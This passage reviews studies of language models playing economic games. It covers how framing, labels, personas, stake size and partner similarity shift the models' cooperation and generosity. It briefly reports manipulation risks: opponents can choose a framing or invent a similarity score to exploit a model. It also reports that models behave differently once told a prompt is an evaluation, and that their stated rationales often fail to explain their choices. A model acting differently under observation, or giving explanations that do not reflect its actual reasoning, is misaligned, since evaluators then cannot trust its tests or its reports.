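The models often mentioned in their explanations that a story was a prisoner's dilemma. Their choices varied just as much in those cases, so failing to recognise the game can't be the main reason for the variation.

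### Hiding the social setting of a dictator game

Most models in the neutral dictator experiments described earlier shared evenly whatever the amount. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends on whether the task looks like a decision about sharing. The study tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most had between 7 and 27 billion parameters and came from Mistral, Microsoft, Google and AllenAI.

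Most of the models split the money almost equally. Fitting the Fehr–Schmidt utility function to their choices implied a stronger dislike of inequality than people usually show in experiments. But the models kept more for themselves when the researchers hid the social setting, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange. Even switching from the first person to the third person changed the allocations systematically.

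There are at least three possible reasons for the effect of hiding the setting:

- Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and a question about sharing makes it obvious which answer that is.
- The models may have recognised a famous experiment. Their written reasoning sometimes referred to the economics literature, and a currency exchange is harder to connect with it.
- The models may have applied a different norm. Few people think someone changing money should give half of it away.

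If models split evenly because the setting cues them to seek approval, or because they recognize a familiar experiment, the even split is a poor guide to how they treat people in ordinary transactions. If they are following a sharing norm, both choices are defensible. Hiding the setting removes all three possible causes at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Changing only a label or a few words

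Robinson and Burden also tested a much smaller change in wording by giving each model every story twice, once with the cooperative option as A and once as B. Swapping the letters changed the decision in 15% of stories for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. The models usually cooperated less when the cooperative option came second. In most settings the drop was small, but in five of the 60 combinations GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. Some individual reversals may be due to chance, but a consistent drop across many stories is harder to attribute to chance.

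In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) kept the rules of a public goods game fixed and changed the words around them. The game is in effect a prisoner's dilemma for four players. In each of ten rounds, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens for every token they put in, while the group as a whole gets back 1.6.

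Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One version of the prompt was neutral, one described "teammates working together", and one described players competing against "rivals". These versions resemble the framings in an experiment where people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Wall Street Game". On average, neither the cooperative nor the competitive wording significantly changed the models' first contribution, and the estimated effects were about a tenth as large as the effect of training the models to follow instructions.

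That average combines opposite effects in large and small models. Competitive wording lowered contributions in the larger models, as expected from the human result, but raised them in the smaller ones. Teo interprets this to mean that only the larger models understood the wording. However, the competitive prompt also asked players to aim to maximise their own earnings, so the larger models may have been following that instruction rather than reacting to the competitive tone.

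In another test, Teo changed only the name of a sanction. After each round, players could pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from someone else, and the prompt called this a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. The table shows the average contribution in the last round, out of 20 tokens.

| Model size | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
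| 7 billion | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

Contributions were highest under the "punishment" label at three model sizes and lowest at the fourth. The gap between labels reached almost 5 tokens in the 14-billion-parameter model. That would be a large effect, but the averages are given without margins of error, so it's unclear whether the gap is reliable.

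Models differ from people more in the pattern of the effects than in their size. In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, people's generosity followed the moral weight of the verb, but Teo found no such order in Qwen's responses to the four labels. Rewording the prisoner's dilemma also made little difference to most of the models Polachek and colleagues tested. These model tests all used older or smaller models, and none described the player's own choice with a strongly moral word such as "steal", which had the largest effect on people.

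### When is a changed choice a mistake?

It can be reasonable to choose differently when the story changes, because the story contains information about what people expect of each other, how much the players care about one another and whether they will meet again. For example, a person who bargains hard with a rival firm and shares with a friend isn't being inconsistent.

Lorè and Heydari's friends story changes the player's goal as well as the setting. The chief executive's goal is to make the largest profit for the firm, while the friend's goal is to choose the code that is best for the friendship and fits the player's values, with points as the measure. Taken literally, the points already include the value of the friendship, so D is still the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. But it's hard to imagine how leaving a friend with 2 points while taking 10 could be best for the friendship.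 GPT-4 followed the story where it conflicted with the points.

Simple concern for the friend doesn't fully explain this choice. In that version of the prisoner's dilemma, the players earn 10 points between them if both cooperate and 12 if only one does. A player who cared equally about both scores would therefore defect if she expected her friend to cooperate. One of GPT-4's explanations was closer to a norm of loyalty. It described the choice as an important sign of trust because the friends would face the decision only once.

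Saying that a game happens only once doesn't remove all future consequences, because a friendship between the players presumably continues even if the decision never comes up again. Robinson and Burden's instruction to ignore future consequences deals with this more directly, although it still leaves the norms that come with politics, business or sport.

The objection hardly applies to swapping the letters A and B, because they carry no information about norms, relationships or the future that would be a good reason to change a decision. It applies more to renaming a sanction, because "fee" can suggest that the behaviour is allowed at a price, while "punishment" suggests that it was wrong. It applies fully to hiding the social setting of a dictator game, because a fair-minded player would want to know that setting.

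Another approach is to keep the story and change the payoffs. In Prisoner's Delight, C gives both players more points than D, whatever the other player chooses. A selfish, generous or loyal player would therefore choose C, and the only motive for choosing D is to do better than the other player. In the chief executives' story, the goal is the largest profit and relations between the firms are neutral, so players have no such motive. GPT-3.5 still mostly chose D, which is a failure under any reasonable reading of the story.

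Even when a model's response to a story is justified, it can cause problems if someone else writes the story. Lorè and Heydari warn that an opponent could choose a description to manipulate a model, which might not realise that the choice was strategic. People already do something similar, like the recipients who chose to have dictators read the word "steal". A supplier who describes a negotiation as a favour between old friends might get better terms from a model like GPT-4, even if the prices on offer are the same.

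## Does it matter which role a model is given, and who is on the other side?

A prompt usually gives the model a role as well as a story, and researchers use "role" in three ways. It can mean the model's position in the game, such as sender or returner; a character the prompt tells the model to play, such as a ruthless trader; or the party the model decides for, which may be itself or a user. Even a perfectly consistent player has a reason to choose differently when its position changes. It also has a reason when it switches from deciding for itself to deciding for a user, because any money it gives away then belongs to someone else. Assigning a new character directly instructs the model to play differently.

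### Senders and returners

In the trust game, only the sender takes a risk, while the returner just decides whether to repay.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (Google's chatbot before Gemini) in both roles and compared them with people. As senders in a one-shot game without personas, all three models sent about the same share as people did. In a repeated game, Claude opened by sending more than 60%, as people did, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard sent about half.

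In the repeated game, people in the returner role sent back 34% of what they could, ChatGPT-4 sent back 51%, and Bard and Claude sent back between 17% and 21%. If the experimenter triples transfers, as is usual, each dollar sent would bring back $1.02 from a person, $1.53 from ChatGPT-4, and 51 to 63 cents from Bard or Claude. A Claude sender that passed 60 of its 100 points to a Claude returner would then finish the round with 71 to 78 points, less than if it had kept everything.

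All three models are several generations old, but the result shows the risk of testing only one role. Researchers who tested only senders would have concluded that the models play much like people. The same paper describes 2024 work by Xie and colleagues, in which models played 53 personas with names, genders and addresses. Those models also showed some trust, contrary to the prediction that players act selfishly.

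Sending money doesn't always show trust. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, give only the sender $10. Suppose a sender expects nothing back but wants both players to end up with the same amount. She sends $2.50, which triples to $7.50 for the receiver and leaves her with $7.50. In the prompts from *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), both players start with $10, so the same sender, with the same level of trust, sends nothing because any transfer would leave her with less than the receiver.

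Prompt wording can also differ between roles. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the prompt for the returner (the "Banker") states that each player's goal is to earn more, but the prompt for the sender (the "Investor") does not. If a model returned little in this game, that statement might explain it better than the role.

*The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Johnson and Obradovich in which GPT-3.5 played the trust game with a human experimenter. In one condition, the experimenter used his own money and paid the model by donating to OpenAI, its developer. The model was more trusting when the game was hypothetical. But the conditions differed in who benefited as well as in whether the money was real.

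### Changing the budget and the multiplier

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, tested senders with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. They wanted to know whether friendly conversation makes one model trust another, so they first measured how much each model trusted without any conversation. The table shows these baseline scores, where 100% is the most trusting answer. (The paper lists the scores without model names, so the labels assume its usual order.)

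| | $10 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 65% | 75% |

Buyl and colleagues conclude that models invest readily mainly when stakes are low. This conclusion fits Gemini, whose score fell by 25 points, much as the Bangladeshi senders trusted less when more money was at risk. It fits the other two models less well. Each baseline comes from a single reply to each question at temperature zero, which gives no way to estimate a margin of error, and a few different answers could account for GPT-4o's drop.

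A larger budget scales the payoffs, whereas a larger multiplier changes the incentives. If the experimenter multiplies transfers by m, the sender breaks even when the returner sends back 1/m of what arrives, which is a third when m = 3 and a fifth when m = 5. A sender who cares only about money, doesn't mind risk and expects the returner to send back a quarter should therefore keep everything when m = 3 and send everything when m = 5.

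Mannekote and colleagues, *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* and *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* all use a multiplier of three. Because the multiplier doesn't vary, it's hard to tell whether a model that sends half has weighed the likely return or just picked a customary share.

A better experiment would vary the budget and the multiplier (m) separately, with one combination in each prompt. Senders would state how much they expect back, and one version would prevent the returner from sending anything back, to separate trust from generosity. Returners would also need to be tested with several multipliers, because repaying what the sender gave means returning half of the money received when m = 2, but only a fifth when m = 5.

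### Instructions to be generous or ruthless

Phelps and Russell tested whether GPT-3.5 could play in line with a character description. They wrote three descriptions for each of four dispositions, including a "selfless philanthropist" for altruism and a "ruthless equities trader" for competitiveness. A control group had a neutral line or none. They randomly varied formatting, such as capital letters and the order of the options, to create 450 simulated participants, and ran each one on three versions of GPT-3.5 at two temperatures.

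The participants played a one-shot dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earned $5 each if both cooperated and $3 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $7 and the other player earned nothing. The partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit for tat, opening with either cooperation or defection.

| Persona | Cooperation rate, prisoner's dilemma | Share given, dictator game |
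|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The roles rank as their descriptions suggest, unlike in the ten-scale experiment, where "selfish" players cooperated more at the smallest penalties. Phelps and Russell used only one set of payoffs, so they can't say whether this order would hold if the payoffs were scaled. Their control group gave much less than the even split that neutral prompts usually produce. One likely reason is that the dictator instructions told every participant that the object was to earn money for itself.

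A selfish player who knew her partner's strategy would cooperate in 10 of 24 rounds (42%) across the four partners, so a cooperation rate near zero would be the wrong target for the selfish personas. She would always defect against a partner who always cooperates or always defects. Against tit for tat that opens with cooperation, she would earn $22 by always defecting and $32 by cooperating for five rounds and then defecting. The second plan is also best if tit for tat opens with defection.

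The selfish personas' 41% is almost the same, but their choices followed a different pattern. The selfish description made the model less cooperative but did not make it a good selfish strategist. The newest version of GPT-3.5 cooperated at fairly similar rates with all four partners. The two older versions cooperated more with a partner who always cooperated than with one who always defected, although a selfish player would exploit the first. However, a player can't tell a partner who always cooperates from a tit-for-tat player without defecting at least once.

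The partner's behavior mattered more to the cooperative personas. Their odds of cooperating were roughly four to seven times as high with a tit-for-tat partner who started by cooperating as with one who always defected. In the newest version, the altruistic personas cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner.

Models sometimes mispredict how a persona will change their own play. Mannekote and colleagues asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 27B how traits such as age and openness would affect trust. The models then played the sender as 50 personas. For the typical trait, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.80 for Gemma and the smaller Llama and 0.49 for the larger Llama, where 1 means a perfect match. For age, the larger Llama's predicted ranking was the exact reverse of the actual one.

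Including the rules of the game in the question didn't improve the predictions. When the models had to predict dollar amounts, all three ranked the levels of openness correctly but were off by 54 to 56 percentage points on how much of the variation openness explained. Giving the models a researcher's belief about a trait tended to make their play less consistent with that belief. A persona can therefore change the average choice without giving the researcher much control over individual players.

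### Generosity under different system prompts

Einwiller and colleagues object that personas like these don't resemble everyday use of AI. In their dictator experiments, they instead varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. They used a blank prompt, three short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the long prompts of four commercial chatbots: DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

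The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made several models more generous, including Gemini, GPT and Llama. Grok's long prompt had a similar effect on those three, while Claude's had no significant effect on any of the eight models. The paper also lists Llama among the models that hardly changed, which is inconsistent with these results.

These shifts are harder to explain as obedience to the prompt than those in the persona experiment, because chatbot prompts are mostly about things other than dividing money. The shifts may also partly reflect measurement error, since each model converted its own free-text answers into amounts. Still, a test with a one-line system prompt may give a poor estimate of how the same model shares money in a commercial product.

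### A partner who thinks alike

In the earlier ultimatum experiments, some models offered people more than they offered AIs, while Gemma did the opposite. Buyl and colleagues also found that models don't necessarily trust other models more than they trust users. Neither result shows what a model believes about the other AI. That belief could matter a lot if the other AI is a copy of the model.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with instructions to maximise their own points. They told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 3 and the other earned nothing.

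Normally, defecting is better whatever the partner does. But suppose a player expects her partner to make the same choice as her with probability b, and otherwise to defect. Cooperating then earns 2b on average, while defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one half. Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound according to evidential decision theory, because a player's choice is evidence about what a similar partner will do, but not according to causal decision theory, because her choice doesn't cause her partner's.

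When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models never cooperated at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and cooperated fully at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 70% cooperation when the score was 80%, then fell back to zero. GPT-4o seemed to choose almost at random throughout.

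Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the players gave in writing. Players nearly always considered their own points and rarely the total for both, so this cooperation has little to do with kindness. At high scores, up to 96% of their explanations included the argument that similar players will make the same choice.

Five of the models also played with every payoff multiplied by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at one half. Their choices showed no qualitative change. Adding 3 points to each player's payoff when both cooperated meant that cooperating earned 5b, and the threshold fell to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began cooperating at much lower scores, so these three models, at least, responded to the change in incentives and not to larger numbers.

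This result may not contradict the ten-scale experiment, because the largest changes there came from payoffs at or below the standard size, and Kundu and colleagues tested only larger payoffs. They also collected just 10 answers for each combination of model and score, so they could have missed a shift of 15 points. The two experiments differ even more in how often models cooperate overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 40% of choices in the ten-round interrogation game with personas, but almost never in their one-shot game.

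The models gave too much weight to the similarity scores. In one test, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a partner will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. An opponent could exploit such a model by inventing a similarity score and then defecting.

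### Deciding on someone else's behalf

When a model divides a user's money, the user and the recipient may both have views on what it should do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how appropriate each of the 11 whole-pound ways to split £10 would be in a dictator game. Half rated the choices of a human dictator, and half rated those of a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings reflect what people believe others find appropriate.

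In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was when a model made the split or offer. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart.

| Other player's amount, out of 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making this split as dictator | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
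| Rejecting this ultimatum offer | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.17 |

(One of the paper's tables gives the first gap as −0.01, but the confidence interval beside it and a second table both point to −0.10.)

Participants rated an even split the most appropriate choice for both kinds of dictator. They rated the model's splits significantly lower than the same splits by the other dictator whenever the recipient got £7 or less. Niszczota and Antoniou emphasise that this gap was larger for stingy splits than for generous ones. Dislike of stingy machines can't be the whole explanation, because the gap for the even split was almost as large as the largest gap for a stingy one. Some participants may have objected to delegating the decision.

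In the ultimatum game, participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of 6 or more if a model had made it. The researchers suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away. But participants found it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so.

People's behavior may differ from what they consider appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people actually played repeated ultimatum games with an AI. They were more likely to reject low offers from the AI than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones. Recipients may be happy to accept a generous offer from a model even if they think its user could reasonably complain about it.

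## Why would a change in numbers alone move a model's choice?

No experiment has settled this yet. Han and colleagues, whose five models cooperated more or less often when only the size of the penalties changed, suggest four possible causes:

- wording in the prompt that stays fixed while the numbers change;
- the way numbers reach a model as text;
- differences in how companies train their models;
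- a distorted copy of how people respond to stakes.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The ten-scale experiment can't separate them, though its results fit some better than others.

### Fixed wording around changing numbers

As λ rises, the penalties grow, but the interrogation story, the goal and the persona line stay the same. A model that weighs the penalties against this text could therefore change its choice, just as higher stakes could change the choice of the person for whom acting decently is worth a fixed 200 yen.

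For example, suppose the persona line "You are cooperative." makes cooperating as valuable to a player as avoiding 1 penalty point. Defecting saves the player 2λ points if the partner cooperates and 4λ if the partner defects. At λ = 0.1, defecting saves at most 0.4 points, so the player cooperates. At λ = 1, it saves at least 2, so the player defects. The persona line should therefore matter most when the penalties are small, and it should push players in the direction it describes.

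The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative line minus the rate under the selfish line, in percentage points.

| | λ of 0.1 or less | λ of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The line did affect all five models more at small penalties (only slightly more for Claude), but in the wrong direction there. If Qwen and Grok took "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators, their results fit the explanation quite well, because the reversed effect weakens as the penalties grow. Claude's and Gemini's results are harder to explain, because the same line would have to mean one thing next to small penalties and the opposite next to larger ones.

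Han and colleagues propose removing the story or the persona line and keeping the penalties. If cooperation then stops changing with λ, the fixed text was causing the change. Removing the story and the persona line separately would also show which one mattered.

### How the numbers are written

A model may receive "6" as one token but "0.06" as several. Payoffs below 1 are also rare in the text that models learn from. This could explain why much of the change in cooperation happened at or below λ = 1.

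It might also explain some of the irregular jumps, such as the dip in Grok's cooperation at λ = 100. An odd response to particular strings of digits might produce that dip, whereas a gradual change in how much the penalties matter would not.

Han and colleagues ran a small check of this explanation on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They wrote the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two, so 0.60 became 0.600. Cooperation changed by 0.7 percentage points at λ = 0.1 and by 1.1 points at λ = 1, and neither change was statistically significant. When they kept three decimal places and raised λ from 0.1 to 1, cooperation changed by 9.6 points (p = 0.0018).

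An extra zero at the end of each number is therefore very unlikely to explain the scale effect in this model. So is the presence of a decimal point, because penalties written to three decimal places have one at both scales. But the model might still respond to the leading zero in 0.600, which 6.000 lacks. The check is also too imprecise to rule out a formatting effect of a few points, because the reported p-values imply margins of error of about 7 points at λ = 0.1 and 5 points at λ = 1.

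The result may not carry over to other models either. Grok was far more sensitive to scale than Gemini, and nobody ran the check on Grok. Changes to a prompt can affect models very unevenly. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open-weight models play several games and varied how the prompts presented the same information. Only 8 of 71 comparisons showed a significant effect, but listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3 14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B.

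A fuller test, as Han and colleagues suggest, would be to write each penalty in digits, words and scientific notation. If cooperation differed as much between formats as it does between scales, notation would become a much stronger explanation.

### Differences in training

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Companies do this post-training differently, which could be why the same change in λ moves their models in opposite directions. Han and colleagues cite as evidence Qwen and Grok, the two models that inverted the persona line at every scale.

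This is weak evidence about stakes. It suggests that the models handle persona instructions differently, but it doesn't explain why any model's choices depend on λ. The models also differ in size and pretraining data, so post-training may not explain even the persona result.

The two main ultimatum studies suggest different sources for generous offers. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training makes some models too polite, so they give away more than half of the pie. Polachek and colleagues suspect the text used in initial training, because internet writing often favours fairness. They add that many of the models seem to lack a sense of how much stake size should matter. Neither study compared a model before and after post-training.

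The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) offers some support for the first guess. Based on comparisons between models and people, it concludes that post-training can push a model's answers away from human ones.

Han and colleagues propose comparing the base version of an open-weight model, before post-training, with the instruction-tuned version. Both share the same original training text, so if only the tuned version responds to λ, post-training is the likely cause. The comparison seems worth making because instruction training changed first contributions far more than wording did in Teo's public goods experiments. However, a base model tends to continue a text rather than answer a question, so it may give fewer usable replies.

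### A distorted copy of human behaviour

Models learn from text written by people who care more about large sums than small ones. A model might have learned to associate big numbers with important decisions, and it might choose differently when a decision looks important.

Han and colleagues doubt that models simply reproduce the human response to stakes. For people, the effect is usually modest, tends to go in one direction within a game, and appears when the sums are large relative to income. The changes in the models' choices were sometimes huge, went in opposite directions, and were often largest where the penalties were tiny. The models could still have learned a distorted version of the human response, but this explanation is hard to refute because almost any pattern could count as a distortion.

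The proposed test is to give the model a prompt without numbers. But a prompt that only ranks outcomes gives no way to raise the stakes, so it can't show whether a model responds to how important the outcomes are.

Changing the units would better test why numbers move a model's choice. Six years in prison is much worse than six days, while 48 hours is as bad as two days. A model that had learned what matters to people might respond to a change from days to years, but it should ignore a change from two days to 48 hours. Gemini 2.0 Flash might well fail this test, since it gave away a larger share of "BTC" than of "Bitcoin".

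### The reasons models give

Models often explain their choices, but these explanations may not show what caused them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, writes out its reasoning before it replies. According to Polachek and colleagues, in this reasoning it works out how little it can offer without risking rejection and refers to material from its training.

In many of the short rationales that Araujo and Uhlig collected, the models also treat rejection as the main danger and recommend giving up more of the pie to avoid it. When they mention fairness, it is most often as a way to get the offer accepted. In one case, Mistral 7B advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI, to improve the user's chance of ending up with something.

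That reason only weakly supports that offer. An even split would give the user $5 if accepted, so keeping $1 for certain is better on average only if the AI would reject an even split more than 80% of the time. When Mistral played an AI responding to a person, the minimum offer it would accept averaged about 47% of the pie.

Other rationales misuse game theory, for example by appealing to tit for tat in a game that happens only once. (Araujo and Uhlig also criticise the claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium. That claim is defensible, because any split is a Nash equilibrium if the responder would reject anything less, although a very generous one is not subgame-perfect.)

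Araujo and Uhlig warn that a rationale does not reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. In their study, many models moved away from an even split when the stakes or the opponent changed but still justified their offers in terms of fairness, so those rationales can't explain the change. Fear of rejection also can't explain why half of the models that Polachek and colleagues tested gave more as dictators, when nobody could reject the gift.

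Araujo and Uhlig's format puts the rationale before the amounts, so the rationale can influence the numbers that follow it. But the prompt could also make both a certain argument and a certain offer likely without the argument affecting the offer, so the order alone doesn't show that one caused the other. One test would be to delete the argument about rejection from a rationale and let the model continue from there. If it still made the same offer, that argument was probably not the cause.

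Asking a model for the reasons behind its choice can also change that choice. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 8B cooperated every time under the standard prompt. With an instruction to reason step by step, its cooperation rate fell by 99 percentage points.

### Larger numbers with no other player

If the size of the numbers matters only because of a model's attitude to the other player, it should not matter when there is no other player. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B make 25 investment decisions in a row. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. The return on each point changed from round to round.

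The researchers then scored how consistent the 25 choices were. A score of 1 means a single set of preferences could explain them all. A score of 0.80 means the contradictions disappear only if one shrinks the budgets by 20% when comparing the choices. People usually average between 0.88 and 0.98 on similar tasks.

In other conditions, Wang and colleagues multiplied all the returns by 10, 100 or 1,000. They report a decline in consistency only for Qwen. The table shows Qwen's average scores, including those from a second task in which it divided the points between itself and an anonymous person.

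| | Original returns | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing alone | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.802 |
| Dividing with another person | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.968 | 0.935 |

Qwen's choices became less consistent as the numbers grew, more so when nobody else was involved. So at least one small model can be sensitive to the size of numbers without a partner, a crime story or a selfish persona. The rarity of payoffs below 1 can't fully explain this sensitivity, because here the numbers became larger.

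Part of the decline may come from the prompt, which included a worked example with returns of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point. The researchers left this example unchanged when they multiplied the real returns by up to 1,000. Putting all 25 investment decisions into one prompt also lowered Qwen's consistency score, to 0.739, a bigger drop than multiplying the returns by 1,000 caused.

The other three models may still have changed their choices. A person who invests boldly with small sums and cautiously with large ones can score 1 at every scale, because each score compares only choices made at the same scale. The experiment measured whether larger numbers made models contradict themselves, not whether the models became more cautious or less generous.

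### No real stakes and a familiar game

Another obvious explanation is that none of the money is real, but this doesn't explain a scale effect by itself. A model loses nothing by choosing badly, so incentives can't influence its choices as they might influence a person's. But penalties of 0.6 and 6,000 are equally unimportant to a player who receives nothing either way. The lack of real stakes may leave a model's choice open to other influences, but something else must then make the choice depend on λ.

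Mentioning payment in the prompt also seems to have little effect, at least on consistency. The largest change Wang and colleagues describe after removing the payment rule is a drop of 0.004 in GPT-4o's investment score. Attaching real consequences is harder. Johnson and Obradovich came closest with a trust game that included donations to OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether a model would treat a donation of $1 differently from one of $1,000.

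A model may also behave differently if it takes the prompt for a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a task called Donation Bet. Most of the models showed few signs of suspecting an evaluation. When the researchers began each prompt by saying it was an evaluation, the bias fell sharply in almost all the models they retested. Donation Bet is not one of the four games, but the result suggests that models can behave differently in an obvious experiment than in what looks like a real request.

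The prisoner's dilemma is one of the best-known experiments in the social sciences, so a model could recall how players are supposed to behave in it. But recognising the game can't by itself explain why cooperation changes with λ, because the interrogation story makes it recognisable at every scale. Cooperation at λ = 1 also doesn't stand out, as it should if models had memorised an answer for the standard penalties. For each of the five models, the rate at λ = 1 falls between the rates at 0.5 and 2 or within three points of one of them.

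Araujo and Uhlig looked for copied experimental results in their models' rationales and found little sign of them. Given their warning about rationales, this is only weak evidence against copying.

Bin Tareaf used a stronger method, changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer became wrong. In his altered ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should therefore reject any offer below 40, while one who relies on remembering how people usually play would reject only offers below about a third of the total. Each model responded to a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points in both the standard and the altered game.

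Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its cutoff in the right place. It was the only one with special training in reasoning, and it rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time. Qwen3 32B came closest to repeating the human result. In the altered game it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Two models moved their cutoff part of the way, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer in both games, so it took 10 points when it could have had 40.

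Some models also seemed to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma from memory. Three of ten defected in the last round even when the altered payoffs gave them no reason to. But most of the failures in the ultimatum game seem to come less from memory than from not working out what each choice would earn.

All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so stronger models may do much better. Scale invariance is a prediction about players who compare what their actions will earn. If a model doesn't reliably make that comparison, we have little reason to expect its choices to stay the same when the numbers change.

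## Does cooperation in small or abstract games predict conduct elsewhere?

For some models, the cooperation rate in one small-stakes game predicts their choices at other stakes fairly well. It predicts their choices in other games less well, and the evidence on whether it predicts their conduct in practical work comes mainly from one study with mixed results. A model can be predictable in one of these ways but not the others. For example, it may behave the same way at $10 and $10,000 in one game but differently in another game.

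### The same game at another stake

Suppose an evaluator ran the ten-round interrogation game only with the standard penalties (λ = 1) and used each model's cooperation rate to predict its rate at the nine other scales that Han and colleagues tested. The table shows how far off her predictions would have been, in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows the errors if she had instead predicted the five models' average rate at λ = 1 (60.5%) for every model.

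| | Average error | Largest error | Average error using the five-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 7.2 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.7 | 9.8 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.6 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.8 | 53.5 | 20.7 |

For Claude, Gemini and Qwen, one measurement at the standard scale (λ = 1) predicted the model's rates at other scales much better than the group average did. For GPT, it was slightly worse than the group average, so testing GPT at λ = 1 did not help predict its rates at the other scales. For Grok, it was a little better than the group average, but both predictions were far off.

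An evaluator who only wants to know which model cooperates most needs the models' ranking to stay the same across scales, even if their cooperation rates change. The next table ranks the models at each scale, with 1 for the most cooperative.

| λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
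| Grok | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

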